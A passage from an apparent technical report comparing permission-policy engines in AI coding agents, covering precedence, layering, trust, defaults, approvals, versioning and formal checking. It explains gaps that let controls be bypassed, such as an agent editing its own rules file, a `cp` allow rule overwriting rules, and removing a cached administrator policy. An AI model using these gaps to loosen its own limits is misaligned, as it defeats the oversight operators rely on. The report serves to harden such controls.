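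AWS also offers Cedar for agents in Bedrock AgentCore, and its *Understanding Cedar policies* describes the same three steps. Rule B of the example has no counterpart there because Cedar doesn't return ask. Leaving the rule out lets calls 2 and 4 run, while writing it as a forbid stops everyone from pushing. Call 6 is denied either way. A team that wants human approval has to build it outside the policy language.

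### Exceptions and misplaced rules

A strictest-wins engine can't express an exception to a broad deny. Suppose a team wants to block all of an agent's skills, which are packaged instructions it can load for a task, except one called `effect`. Under strictest-wins, the broad deny still blocks `effect`, whatever allow rule the team adds. OpenCode supports the exception with two rules, a deny for every skill followed by an allow for `effect`. Gemini CLI supports the same kind of exception if the allow rule has a higher priority than the deny rule.

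Claude Code has a limited way around this for file paths. In a deny or ask list, a pattern that starts with `!` removes paths from the rules before it. For example, `Read(*.env)` followed by `Read(!sample.env)` blocks every file whose name ends in `.env`, except files named `sample.env`. Anthropic documents several limits:

- The exception must come after the rule it narrows.
- It affects only rules from the same source, so a project can't use it against an organisation's deny rule.
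- It can't narrow a pattern that starts with `/`, `~/` or `//`.
- It can't reopen a file inside a directory that another rule blocks as a whole. With `secrets/**` denied, `!secrets/public/**` has no effect.

Because of the first limit, order matters in this part of a Claude Code policy, although it doesn't in the rest. The exception only removes a path from the deny rule, so whether the agent may read the file then depends on other rules, the permission mode or the default.

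An author can also drop the broad deny rule and rely on the default. Any rule takes precedence over the default, so if the default is deny, each allow rule works as an exception. This suits a policy that should permit only a short list of calls. It doesn't help when the author wants to block one directory but leave most others open.

Ordered and prioritised rules make exceptions easy, but the same freedom lets one misplaced rule undo the others. Suppose a developer gets tired of approving pushes and appends rule F, `allow shell git push *`, to the example:

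| Call | Strictest wins | Last match, A to F |
|---|---|---|
| 2. `git push origin main` | ask | allow |
| 3. `git push --force origin main` | deny | allow |
| 4. `git push origin main --force` | ask | allow |

Under last match, the new rule also allows the forced push in call 3, though the developer only wanted to stop the prompts. Under strictest-wins, it changes nothing for these calls, because an added allow rule can't override a matching ask or deny rule and only opens calls that would otherwise get the default. To stop the prompts, the developer would have to edit or delete rule B, which is at least a visible change to the rule that caused them.

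Strictest-wins is therefore the better method for prohibitions that have to hold, although it makes exceptions clumsier. Ordering is more useful for rules about convenience. OpenCode combines the two by running a separate list, called policies, after the ordered rules. Policies can turn an allow or an ask into a deny but never grant access. If someone chooses to always allow a command while working, the saved approval also doesn't override a deny in the configuration, even though the approval came later.

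### Layers with different owners

Rules often come from several owners. An organisation may set rules for every employee, a developer for every project on one machine, and a team for everyone who opens its repository. The product's designers then have to choose whether the winner of a conflict between two owners' rules depends on what each rule decides (allow, ask or deny) or on who wrote it.

Gemini CLI ranks the owners first. It adds the layer's base number to the rule's own priority, which can be any whole number from 0 to 999:

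$$p_{\text{final}} = \text{layer} + \frac{\text{priority}}{1000}$$

The base numbers are 1 for the built-in rules, 2 for extensions, 3 for the workspace, 4 for the user and 5 for the administrator. A rule's priority adds a fraction that is always below 1, so priorities only order rules within a layer. A user's highest possible rule comes to 4.999, and an administrator's lowest comes to 5.000.

This stops users from overriding administrators' deny rules, but it also stops them from overriding administrators' allow rules. If an administrator allows `git *` with priority 0 and a user denies `git push` with priority 999, the push runs. In Claude Code the user's deny would win, because a deny at any level blocks the call, so a user can be stricter than the organisation but not more lenient.

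OpenCode combines the layers into one ordered list, with general rules first and the rules for a particular agent last. The agent's rules take precedence, so an agent's definition can turn a general deny into an allow. Organisations can prevent this with OpenCode's separate policies list, in which global and centrally managed policies override a project's configuration.

Docker's agent merges a user's global rules with the rules in the agent's own file. A deny from either source blocks the call, and an allow from either source approves it if no deny matches. The user's safety mode, which sets how cautious the session is, can override ask rules from both sources. For example, an agent's author might add an ask rule for a tool that reads customer records. If the tool is marked read-only, a user in "balanced" mode gets no prompt, because that mode runs read-only tools without asking. Ask rules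 that someone sets for the current session always prompt.

Docker's reason is that an agent's author is often a stranger whose file the user downloaded. The author can also suggest a safety mode, which applies only if the user hasn't chosen one. The file could therefore put such a user in "autonomous" mode, which runs everything that no rule stops, so Docker recommends that users read third-party files or set a mode in their own settings.

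### Project rules and the user's trust

A repository can contain permission rules that apply to anyone who opens it. This is useful within a team, but a stranger's repository could include a rule that allows every shell command. Claude Code therefore doesn't apply a project's allow rules until the user accepts a trust dialog that lists them. Deny and ask rules apply immediately because they can only restrict what the agent does.

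That reasoning depends on the strictest matching rule winning. If the last match wins instead, a project's ask rule could come after a user's deny rule and override it, turning a refusal into a prompt that someone might approve. A harness with ordered rules would also have to hold back untrusted ask rules, or ensure that they can't override a deny from another layer.

According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex loads a project's rules, including those that forbid actions, only after the developer trusts the project. Treating the rule file as a single unit is simpler to explain, but it means that a team's ban on forced pushes has no effect in a fresh copy of the repository until the developer trusts it. In Gemini CLI, the workspace layer is currently disabled, so a deny rule committed to the project has no effect.

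Claude Code also reads a personal settings file in the project directory. Allow rules in this file normally need no separate approval, but if git tracks the file, Claude Code treats it as part of the repository and doesn't apply those rules until the user trusts the project. Without this check, an attacker could avoid the trust dialog by putting allow rules in the personal file instead of the shared one.

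Non-interactive runs never show the trust dialog, so the project's allow rules apply only if someone has established trust beforehand. An automated job that works on a developer's machine may therefore lack permissions on a build server.

### When an organisation's rules hold

In Claude Code, users and projects can't override rules in the organisation's managed settings, even with command-line options. The organisation can also make its settings the only source of permission rules, in which case users' own deny rules no longer apply either. Codex lets administrators enforce restrictive rules in a separate requirements file. A user's allow rule can't weaken these rules, because Codex applies the strictest decision.

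In Azure SRE Agent, only administrators can write ask and deny rules, which apply everywhere. Rules for one agent or one conversation can only allow. According to Microsoft's documentation, these narrower rules can never weaken a global deny, and the order of evaluation supports that. They can cancel a global ask, however, because allow rules are evaluated before ask rules. Any user can add an allow rule for a conversation, so an administrator can't rely on an ask rule to enforce approval for deployments.

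A hook is a script that the harness runs before a tool call, and it can return its own decision. In Azure SRE Agent, a hook that returns allow overrides every rule, including a global deny. Only administrators can create hooks, and the system logs each override. In Claude Code, deny and ask rules still apply when a hook returns allow, as Anthropic explains for its Agent SDK, but a hook can block a call that a rule allows.

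Claude Code add-ons that Anthropic calls "mods" can go further than hooks. An installed mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the machine has no managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login. Otherwise, the refusal stands unless the organisation decides differently. The strictest rule still takes precedence among the rules, but software outside the rule list can replace the result.

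Many harnesses also have a mode, often called "yolo", that skips approval prompts. Deny rules in Claude Code and Docker's agent still block calls in this mode. Gemini CLI implements the mode as a high-priority allow rule in the built-in layer, so by the formula a user's or administrator's deny rule still outranks it. Hermes has a fixed list of twelve patterns for catastrophic commands, such as erasing the whole filesystem. According to Barbaste and colleagues, it also reads the yolo setting only at startup, so that text planted by an attacker can't switch the mode on later.

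Gemini CLI loads an organisation's rules from a standard administrator directory, but ignores the directory if ordinary users can write to it or, on Linux and macOS, if root doesn't own it. This stops users from adding rules with administrator rank, but it also means one wrong file permission makes Gemini CLI ignore every rule in the directory, including the organisation's deny rules. Administrators can name additional policy directories with a command-line option or system setting. Gemini CLI doesn't check who owns these, but ignores them if the standard directory already contains a policy.

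### Default decisions

In the example the default is always ask, and it decides only call 6, `npm test`. In Docker's agent, the default depends on both the safety mode and a label. The program labels each call as safe, destructive or unknown, based on a list of shell commands and on the marks that tools carry:

| Mode | Safe | Destructive | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| strict | ask | ask | ask |
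| balanced | allow | ask | ask |
| restricted | allow | deny | deny |
| autonomous | allow | allow | allow |

Unknown calls, such as commands missing from Docker's list, get the same decision as destructive ones in every mode.

A documented default can also have no effect. OpenCode's default for unmatched calls is to ask, but every agent starts with a built-in list whose first rule allows every action on every resource, so every call matches a rule. If a user adds rules A to E, the built-in rule allows `npm test`. To get the decisions in the table, the user has to put a rule that asks about everything before rule A. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode asked before the agent accessed files outside the project, but the current documentation doesn't list such a prompt among the defaults.

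Azure SRE Agent similarly runs an unmatched call unless the tool or its connector requires approval. In A3S Code, switching off the permission system allows every call, even those that match deny rules. A reviewer who reads only the rules in a file would miss these cases.

Like Gemini CLI and Claude Code's "dontAsk" mode, other tools turn ask into deny when nobody is present to answer. Docker's "restricted" mode overrides ask rules in the agent's file with its own decision, which is to deny anything not labelled safe. Barbaste and colleagues report that OpenCode rejects all asks in runs without a user interface, and that Claude Code denies calls from its background subagents that would otherwise prompt the user. Azure SRE Agent's "Autonomous" mode instead automatically approves calls that match an ask rule.

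If ask is turned into deny in the strictest-wins decisions, `git status` is the only one of the six example calls that runs, so the overnight job can't push its work or run the tests. Turning ask into allow lets the job do both, but it also allows the forced push in call 4. An author who relies on ask to catch calls that the deny rules fail to match loses that protection in an unattended run, unless the product turns ask into deny.

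The case for default deny is strongest for such runs. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports on guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and three AWS specialists. They call default deny at the tool call the most critical architectural pattern for securing agents, and name Cedar and Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine, as ways to apply it. One argument is that the check still works when an attacker has manipulated the model or when monitoring has no baseline yet for normal behaviour. The guidance is based on expert judgement rather than a measured comparison of defaults, and AWS has an interest in Cedar's adoption.

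Default deny also makes the author's omissions easier to find. If the author forgets to allow a harmless command, the agent's work stops and someone adds a rule, whereas a harmful command forgotten under default allow may go unnoticed until it has done damage. Default deny requires a longer list of allow rules and interrupts work more often, especially in software projects, where agents use many different commands. Default ask avoids some of those interruptions by letting a person approve the missing command on the spot, but this works only while someone is there and reads the prompts.

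However, a strict default can't compensate for broad allow rules. Changing the example's default from ask to deny affects only `npm test`. Rule A still matches every git command, so the default never applies to them. A team that adopts default deny and then adds allow rules like `git *` to reduce interruptions gives up much of the protection.

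## How policies are created, changed and versioned

The policy in force on a developer's machine usually combines rules that colleagues reviewed, rules that an administrator delivered, and rules that the harness saved when the developer answered a prompt. A commit in the project's repository identifies only some of these rules.

### Where rules come from

One of OpenAI's rules for its own engineers lets Codex run `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` and `kubectl logs`, which inspect programs on a cluster of servers. OpenAI puts a justification next to the pattern that matches these commands, so a reviewer can check whether the pattern allows more than the justification supports.

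Anthropic and OpenAI both let administrators deliver rules to many machines at once through a file on each machine, a web console, or mobile device management (MDM), the software that companies use to configure employees' computers. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* requires every administrator command rule in Codex to either prompt or forbid, so these rules can only tighten the policy. Administrators can also write separate policies for groups of users, but Codex applies only the first group policy that matches, without filling gaps from later ones. A developer in two groups may therefore miss restrictions meant for the second.

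People can also create a rule without opening a file. The harness's approval prompts often include an option, such as "don't ask again", that saves an allow rule.

### From one approval to a lasting rule

The same answer creates different rules in different products:

| | What the saved rule covers | Where it applies | Where the harness stores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | the command with any arguments, such as `npm test *` | the whole repository | `.claude/settings.local.json` |
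| Codex | a command prefix, which the model may have proposed | all of the user's projects | `~/.codex/rules/default.rules` |
| Gemini CLI | the approved tool, in the current mode and more permissive ones | future sessions | not named in its policy documentation |
| OpenCode | a pattern that the tool proposes, such as `git status *` | the project | an SQLite database |

In Claude Code, approving call 6 of the example policy this way allows `npm test` in every later session in that repository, including sessions in subdirectories. Claude Code offers this option only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow, and approvals to modify files last only until the session ends. For a compound command, it saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval, up to five. Approving `git status && npm test` therefore saves a rule for `npm test`, not for the whole line.

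These rules normally don't go through code review. When Claude Code first writes the local settings file in a repository that doesn't already ignore it, it adds the file to the user's global list of files that git ignores, according to Anthropic's settings documentation. This keeps one developer's approvals from spreading to the team, but nobody else sees them. Codex keeps its file in the user's home directory, outside any project's repository. Barbaste and colleagues found in OpenCode's source code that its newer engine stores the rules in a database, which is even harder to read or compare than a text file.

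In Codex, the model can propose the prefix to save, and OpenAI advises users to review it carefully. A source code change, *chore(core) Restrict model-suggested rules (#11671)*, stops Codex from offering 46 dangerous prefixes, including `git`, `sudo`, `python3` and `bash`. It also includes a test that Codex offers no rule when an existing rule requires a prompt for the command, so Codex wouldn't offer to save `git push` under rule B.

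The list has gaps because Codex compares it with the whole proposed prefix. Codex rejects `python -c` but accepts `python -c` followed by a particular program, which is reasonable because that rule is much narrower. But the list omits `bash -c`, although a saved rule for `bash -c` would be just as broad as one for `sh -c` or `bash -lc`, which are both listed. The change also doesn't affect existing rules, so a user who saved a rule for `git` earlier still has it.

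In Gemini CLI, an approval given in one mode also applies in more permissive modes. From least to most permissive, the modes are `plan`, `default`, `autoEdit` and `yolo`, so an approval in `default` mode doesn't apply in the read-only `plan` mode, but one in `plan` mode applies in all four. The documentation treats an approval in `plan` mode as a deliberate choice to trust the tool everywhere, but a user who only wanted to finish some research may not have meant that.

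According to OpenCode's documentation, answering "always" lasted for the rest of the session in version 1, but creates a permanent rule for the project in version 2. The tool proposes the rule's pattern, and some tools propose `*`, which covers every use of that tool. OpenCode recommends removing broad approvals that are no longer needed, but users who remember version 1 may not know that their approvals are now permanent.

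### A change from commit to rollback

Suppose a team narrows rule A to a few harmless git subcommands, and a colleague approves the change.

The resulting commit has a hash, a short value that git computes from the files and their history. Any edit to the policy file gives a different commit hash. But two developers on the same commit can still have different policies, because their personal rules and saved approvals differ. To identify the policy in force, a harness would have to compute a hash over every layer it loaded:

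$$h(P) = H(L_1, L_2, \dots, L_n)$$

Here $H$ is a cryptographic hash function and $L_1$ to $L_n$ are the layers in a fixed order, including command-line options and saved approvals. Two machines with the same $h(P)$ have the same rules.

The new version then has to reach each machine. For a project file, each developer has to pull the commit. In Claude Code, they also have to start the session in the directory that contains the shared settings file, because Claude Code doesn't look for that file in parent directories. It usually reads the local settings file, which holds the developer's own saved approvals, from the root of the repository. A developer who starts in a subdirectory may get those approvals without the team's deny rules.

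Codex has a more elaborate delivery system for policies from OpenAI's web console. It works as follows when a user starts Codex and signs in:

1. Codex looks for a local copy of the policy that is valid, unexpired and matches the user's identity.
2. If it finds none, it requests the policy from OpenAI's service, with retries.
3. If the request succeeds, Codex saves a signed copy for later starts.
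4. If the request fails, Codex runs without this layer.

A signature lets a program detect whether a file has changed since its owner signed it. It can't help in step 4, where no valid copy exists. An administrator's ban on forced pushes would then be missing, and someone able to delete the local copy and block the request might cause this on purpose. Administrators can reduce the risk by also putting the same restrictions in a system file, which Codex reads separately.

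The products also differ in when a delivered change takes effect:

| Change | When it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Codex, edited rules file | at the next start |
| Codex, policy from MDM | at the next start |
| Claude Code, rule changed in the `/permissions` dialog | at the next tool call, even within the same turn |
| Claude Code, edited settings file | during the session, when Claude Code detects the edit |
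| Claude Code, policy from MDM or the console | on a schedule |

OpenAI says that a policy change saved in the Codex web console applies immediately to the users it covers, but its description of the local copy suggests that a machine with an unexpired copy would start with the old policy. Codex usually waits for a restart to apply changes, but network approvals are an exception. *core-agent-ide/codex-rs/execpolicy*, a copy of part of Codex's source code, includes a February 2026 change that saves these approvals as rules and immediately updates the running network proxy. It does not save rules for very broad patterns such as `*`.

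If rule changes take effect only after a restart, the rules stay constant throughout a session, which makes the session easier to reconstruct. But a session that runs for days keeps permissions that the team has already withdrawn. Applying changes immediately avoids this problem, but a single session can then run under several versions of the rules, which requires more record-keeping. For a tool that can delete data or publish code, withdrawing permission quickly is worth that extra work.

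That record has to include the policy version with every decision, because the policy can change between calls in the same session. tianpan.co's *Policy-as-Code for Agents*, a practitioner's blog post, recommends logging the version as a separate field next to the agent, the user, the tool, the decision and the time. Its example is a regulator asking a company to prove that its agent did not open a customer's billing record on a certain day. Without the version, the log would show what the engine decided but not which rules led to the decision. Claude Code can run a hook whenever it detects a change to a settings file, which a team can use to log the new version, but the hook doesn't run for policies that arrive through MDM or the console.

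If the new version causes trouble, the team can roll back by reverting the commit. This restores the old text under a new commit hash, while a hash of the text alone returns to its old value. Logging both hashes shows that the rules are the same as before and that someone restored them deliberately. A rollback must be delivered and activated like any other change, and it doesn't remove approvals that people saved in the meantime.

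A faulty version can also remove rules without a rollback. Claude Code's settings files are strict JSON, so one extra comma makes a file invalid. An interactive session shows the error and offers to fix the file. A non-interactive run skips a broken project or user file and continues with the rest, so an overnight job would run without the deny rules in that file. A team can prevent this by checking the file's syntax before merging a change. A harness that kept using the last valid version would be safer still.

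### Approvals that outlast a policy version

A permission prompt can stay open for hours, and the policy may change in the meantime. Suppose the agent requests `git push origin main`, and rule B triggers a prompt. Before the developer answers, an administrator delivers a new policy version that denies all pushes. The developer then approves the call. If the harness treats that approval as final, it runs a push that the current policy forbids.

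To prevent this, the harness can evaluate the call again just before running it. With $P_2$ as the policy now in force, an approved call should run only if

$$D(t, a, \sigma, P_2) \neq \text{DENY}$$

The approval then still satisfies an ask rule, but it can't override a deny rule. The harness also has to tie the approval to the exact arguments so that the agent can't use it for a different push. A stricter harness would discard the approval whenever the policy version changes and ask again. The person would get some extra prompts but would answer them with the current rules and their justifications in view.

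Claude Code makes a similar second check for files. When a tool opens a file, Claude Code confirms that the path still leads to the location it approved. The path may lead to a different file by then, for example because someone has replaced a symbolic link.

Saved approvals cause a slower version of this problem. Suppose a developer has saved an allow rule for `npm test`, and the team later changes the default from ask to deny. Call 6 still runs, because any matching rule takes precedence over the default. Removing an allow rule from the shared file doesn't stop the call either if the developer has a saved copy of the rule. To withdraw a permission from everyone, the new version needs an explicit rule against the call.

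In Claude Code and Codex, a new ask or deny rule is enough to override a saved approval, because the strictest decision wins. In OpenCode, a new deny rule is sure to work, but a new ask rule may not bring the prompt back. Teams that want broader protection could make saved approvals expire after some time, or tie each one to the policy version in force when the person gave it. Both remedies mean people are asked again, so they suit risky commands better than routine ones such as `npm test`.

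### The same rules under a different engine

A hash of the rules doesn't fully identify a policy, because the engine also determines what the rules mean. Anthropic's permissions documentation notes many changes to Claude Code by version number. In each of these cases the text of the rule stays the same:

| Version | Rule | Change in what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.228 | deny `Read` for a path | now also stops the `Write` tool on that path |
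| 2.1.257 | `Read` rules | now cover a file that a shell command takes as input with `<` |
| 2.1.268 | deny `Read(//etc/**)` on macOS | now also covers `/private/etc`, where `/etc` leads |
| 2.1.268 | deny `WebFetch` | no longer blocks reading artifacts, which are pages published on claude.ai |
| 2.1.269 | `Edit` rules | now cover files that the `tee` command writes |
| 2.1.292 | allow `Read` | no longer approves reads from network paths |

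Before the change in 2.1.257, rule E, which denies reading `.env` files, didn't cover the input file in `cat < repo/.env`. An investigator who knew only the policy's hash might conclude that the engine had malfunctioned, even though it had worked as designed for its version.

Most of these updates make a policy stricter, so going back to an older engine can reopen gaps. The `WebFetch` change makes a policy looser instead. A team that relied on the rule to keep an agent away from artifacts lost that protection when it upgraded, even though its policy file had not changed.

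Gemini CLI's documentation shows a larger redesign, from three policy layers to five. An earlier edition lists built-in rules, the user and the administrator, and the current table adds extensions and the workspace between the built-in rules and the user. A user's rule with priority 100 therefore moved from 2.100 to 4.100. The current text still refers to three layers, and its worked examples put the same rule at 3.100, which would fit a scheme with four. The original three layers keep the same order in all these schemes, so the renumbering alone doesn't change which of them wins, but logged priorities can't be interpreted without the engine's version.

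The redesign also changed how rules name MCP tools. In the earlier edition, `my-server__*` matches all tools from a server, while the current one uses names that start with `mcp_`. The documentation includes a guarantee that rules with old subagent names will keep working, but none for MCP tools. A deny rule written in the older form no longer matches anything, unless the engine still accepts that form.

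Because the workspace layer is disabled, nobody notices if its rules are wrong. If a later release turns the layer on, an ordinary upgrade could activate forgotten rules, including allow rules that outrank the built-in ones.

OpenCode changed its defaults between versions. Version 1 denied reading `.env` files and asked before the agent accessed files outside the project. Version 2 asks before reading `.env` files and allows access to files outside the project, so a user who has written no rules gets different decisions in each version. OpenCode has also replaced the parser that splits shell commands with a new scanner. An earlier edition of the version 2 documentation describes the scanner as experimental, while the current edition describes it as the built-in method, so its errors on commands it can't parse now affect every user.

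The decision $D_e(t, a, \sigma, P)$ also depends on the engine's version $e$, so a log should record the pair $(h(P), e)$. When someone compares two policy versions by replaying old calls, $e$ has to stay fixed, or they can't tell whether the policy or the engine changed a decision. Claude Code lets administrators set a minimum version, which prevents the use of older engines but doesn't keep everyone on the same version.

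### Keeping the agent from editing its policy

A coding agent edits files, and its permission rules are often stored in files in the same project. Suppose rule C refuses a forced push, and the agent then removes the rule from the settings file. Because Claude Code reloads edited settings during a session, the agent could soon request the push again and get a different decision. The policy would then no longer limit the model independently. A model might remove the rule without malice, because it treats the refusal as a configuration error and tries to fix it.

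Claude Code treats directories such as `.claude` and `.git` as protected paths and runs extra checks on writes to them. The checks also cover shell redirection and the `tee` command, which could otherwise change a settings file without the editing tool. They apply even when a symbolic link makes the target look like an ordinary file. However, Claude Code skips the prompts for protected paths in `bypassPermissions` mode. A team that uses this mode can add a deny rule such as `Edit(.claude/**)`, and a sandbox to stop scripts from writing to the directory directly.

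Codex protects its policy through the operating system. According to Barbaste and colleagues, its sandbox makes `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` read-only, even inside a directory where the agent can otherwise write. This also stops a Python script from changing the rules. But the sandbox doesn't cover commands that match an allow rule, so an allow rule for `cp`, which copies files, could let the agent overwrite the rules file. The new rules would take effect the next time Codex starts.

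File ownership helps protect rules from other users and from programs without administrator rights, so Gemini CLI checks the owner and permissions of the standard administrator directory. Claude Code makes a smaller check before it uses a local settings file at the root of a repository. If the root directory, or its `.git` or `.claude` entry, belongs to another user, Claude Code uses the local file next to the project's shared settings instead. Ownership can't protect a developer's personal rules from an agent that runs under the developer's own account, because the operating system gives the agent the same access as the developer. Protecting those rules requires a sandbox or a separate account for the agent.

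Some settings are too powerful to allow in a project file, even one the agent can't edit. Before version 2.1.257, any Claude Code settings file could turn on `bypassPermissions`, including one in a project's repository. Claude Code now ignores that value in project and local settings, so a user or administrator has to set it elsewhere.

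## What can be proved about a rule set

Testing the example policy on six calls shows how it handles those six. A proof can cover every call the rules could match, including those nobody has thought of. Such a proof requires a mathematical model of the policy, and the simplest model treats each rule as a set of calls.

### Rules as sets of calls

For a rule $r$, let $S(r)$ be the set of calls it matches and $d(r)$ its decision. Let $D_P(c)$ be the decision of policy $P$ on call $c$, with the state of the runtime held fixed. As before, allow < ask < deny. The common faults are then relations between sets:

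| Relation | Condition |
|---|---|
| $r_1$ and $r_2$ conflict | $S(r_1) \cap S(r_2) \neq \varnothing$ and $d(r_1) \neq d(r_2)$ |
| $r$ is redundant in $P$ | $D_{P \setminus \{r\}}(c) = D_P(c)$ for every call $c$ |
| $r$ is unreachable (strictest wins) | $S(r) \subseteq \bigcup_{d(r') > d(r)} S(r')$ |
| $P$ is at most as permissive as $Q$ | $D_P(c) \geq D_Q(c)$ for every call $c$ |

An unreachable rule is always redundant, because removing it changes no decision. Some redundant rules are still reachable, though. For example, `allow git status *` is redundant alongside rule A, but no stricter rule overrides it.

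Rules A and B conflict in every engine, but whether rule B is unreachable depends on the order in which the engine checks rules. If it checks deny, then allow, then ask, rule B is unreachable because every `git push` command is also a `git` command, which rule A allows.

### The classification from firewalls

Much of this vocabulary comes from research on network firewalls. A firewall compares each packet's protocol, addresses and ports with an ordered list of rules and applies the first one that matches. *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues, 2005) proves that exactly one of five set relations holds between any two such rules. It uses these relations, the order of the rules and their actions to define the anomalies below. The last column adds a counterpart from an agent policy in a first-match engine.

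| Anomaly | Meaning | Rating | Agent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | an earlier rule with a different action matches everything this rule matches | error | B placed after A |
| Generalization | a later rule with a different action matches everything this rule matches, and more | warning | B placed before A |
| Correlation | two rules with different actions each match some of the other's packets | warning | D and E |
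| Redundancy | removing the rule changes nothing, because another rule takes the same action | error | `allow git status *` after A |
| Irrelevance | no traffic through this firewall can match the rule | needless overhead | a rule for a tool the agent lacks |

Shadowing is an error because the shadowed rule never takes effect. Generalization is only a warning because administrators use it on purpose to write exceptions, as with rule B in the example. A checker can find every conflict, but it can't tell which ones the administrator intended. *Atomizing Firewall Policies for Anomaly Analysis and Resolution* notes that researchers have since proposed several other classifications.

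Al-Shaer and colleagues also found anomalies between firewalls whose individual rule lists had none. For example, one firewall may block traffic that a later firewall on the path would accept. Similarly, an organisation's deny rule can block an action that a project's rule allows.

Firewall rules are easier to compare than agent rules. Two address prefixes either share no addresses or one contains the other, and Al-Shaer and colleagues split port ranges beforehand so that they don't partly overlap. The path patterns in D and E partly overlap, so a checker for agent rules has to work out which texts match both patterns.

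### A rule that never decides anything

Suppose an administrator, tired of prompts, adds a narrower version of the earlier rule F to the example:

```
F   allow   shell   git push origin *
```

Every command that F matches consists of `git push origin` and some further text. Rule B matches `git push` followed by any text, and `origin` with whatever comes after it is such a text. So $S(F) \subseteq S(B)$. For every call $c$ in $S(F)$, an engine in which the strictest decision wins returns

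$$D(c) = \max_{r \in M(c)} d(r) \;\geq\; d(B) = \text{ask} \;>\; \text{allow}$$

Rule F is unreachable, and the prompts continue. The same is true for compound commands, because F doesn't change the decision on any part of a line.

A checker can find this without knowing anything about git. With Codex's word lists, it only has to notice that `["git", "push"]` is the beginning of `["git", "push", "origin"]`. For patterns with stars it can use finite automata, which are simple machines that read a text character by character and accept or reject it:

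1. Build an automaton that accepts the commands F matches.
2. Build a second one that accepts the commands no stricter rule matches, which here means neither B nor C.
3. Combine them into an automaton that accepts only what both accept.
4. Search it for a path to an accepting state. If there is none, F is unreachable. Otherwise the characters along the path spell a command that F decides.

Step 2 has to consider the stricter rules together, because comparing rules only in pairs can miss an unreachable rule. Suppose one rule allows `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`, a second asks about `gh pr view`, and a third asks about `gh pr list`. Neither ask rule covers the whole allow rule, but together they make it unreachable.

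The result for F depends on the engine. In a last-match engine, F at the end of the list decides every call it matches, as its broader version did. In a first-match engine, F is again unreachable, now because of rule A. If the engine checks deny, allow and ask in that order, F is redundant because A already allows the same pushes.

A useful warning would name rule B as the reason F has no effect. The administrator might then delete B, but that would affect more calls than the pushes to `origin` that F covers.

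### Comparing two policies with a solver

To compare whole policies, a checker can use an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true or shows that there are none. The checker writes each policy as a formula that is true for exactly the calls it permits, and asks the solver for a call on which the two differ:

$$\exists c : P(c) \neq Q(c)$$

Any solution is a counterexample, a concrete call that one policy permits and the other refuses. If the solver shows that no solution exists, the policies agree on every call.

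Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, described Zelkova, Amazon's checker for cloud access policies, in 2018. In Amazon's policy language a deny statement overrides any allow statement, so the formula for a policy is

$$\Big(\bigvee_{s \in \text{Allow}} \varphi_s\Big) \wedge \neg\Big(\bigvee_{s \in \text{Deny}} \varphi_s\Big)$$

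where $\varphi_s$ states which users, actions, resources and conditions statement $s$ covers.

Their example compares two policies for a university course's files. Policy X lets students read the exam, and teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read every file in the course's folder, except that students can't read the answers. The solver confirms that Y permits everything X permits. X does not permit everything Y permits, because Y also lets strangers read other files in the folder, such as the class roster. In firewall terms, Y contains nothing worse than a deliberate exception, even though it makes the folder public.

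Zelkova compares two policies and reports whether the first is less permissive than, more permissive than, equivalent to or incomparable with the second, or it returns "unknown". In 2018 it didn't yet show users a request that explained the answer. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a check that does show users such a request.

In one example, a to-do application has a policy that lets every user create lists and see the lists they own, and a second policy that forbids interns from creating lists. A developer merges the two into a single policy with a condition about interns. The solver finds a request that the old policies permit and the new one refuses, in which an intern, Aaron, asks to see his own lists. The merged policy refuses it because the condition applies to both actions instead of only to creating lists. Across three sample applications, encoding and solving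 such questions took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), two equivalent sets of policies authorise the same requests whatever data the application has on users and resources. A proof that two sets are equivalent therefore still holds after people join or leave a group.

Cedar and Zelkova have only two decisions, allow and deny, but policies that also have ask can be compared with two checks. Policy $P$ is at most as permissive as policy $Q$ exactly when $Q$ allows every call that $P$ allows without a prompt, and $P$ denies every call that $Q$ denies.

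Comparing policies requires a second policy, which a team may not have. Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer instead summarises a single policy as a short list of statements about who has access to what, using a method from *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*. A similar summary of the example would include "any git command runs, except pushes", which might help its author notice how broad rule A is.

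### Why the rule language has to be limited

Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar so that its rules can be translated into logical formulas and compared. The comparison misses no difference between two rule sets (soundness), reports only real differences (completeness), and can always be completed by a correct solver (decidability). They proved soundness and completeness on paper, and in 2024 were still working on a proof that a computer could check.

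These properties depend on three restrictions. Cedar policies have no general loops, and each must fit a schema that lists the application's types of users, resources and actions. The third restriction is in how the translation into formulas handles groups, which can contain other groups but never themselves, directly or indirectly. Stating that rule for all possible groups would make the formulas undecidable, and the solver might run out of time. A single policy refers to only a finite number of users and groups, so the translation states the rule only for those.

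Amazon's cloud policy language has no loops, no arithmetic and no way to measure the length of a string. Even so, its wildcards make comparing two policies PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova answered 99% of one million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds.

Two general solvers still couldn't answer some wildcard questions, such as whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b` (none does), so the team added a third solver based on finite automata. It was the fastest in only 525 of one million checks that had a solution, but in many of those 525 the other two never finished.

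These guarantees are lost when rules are written in a general-purpose language. If a rule can be any program, no checker can decide for every pair of policies whether they agree, because it could then also decide whether any program eventually stops (the halting problem), which is impossible. Claude Code's hooks and Amp's policy plugins are programs of this kind. A proof about a list of rules doesn't cover a hook that can replace the rules' decision.

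Codex rules are easier to check because, although they are written in Starlark, running the file produces a plain list of word prefixes that a checker can compare. Finite automata cannot represent regular expressions with back-references, which require the same text to appear twice.

Cutler and colleagues say that no earlier authorization language had a translation with all three properties. They also measured Cedar's speed against that of Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, and judged the readability of both, but these comparisons don't show how much of a Rego policy a solver could analyse.

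### AgentCap and contradictory conditions

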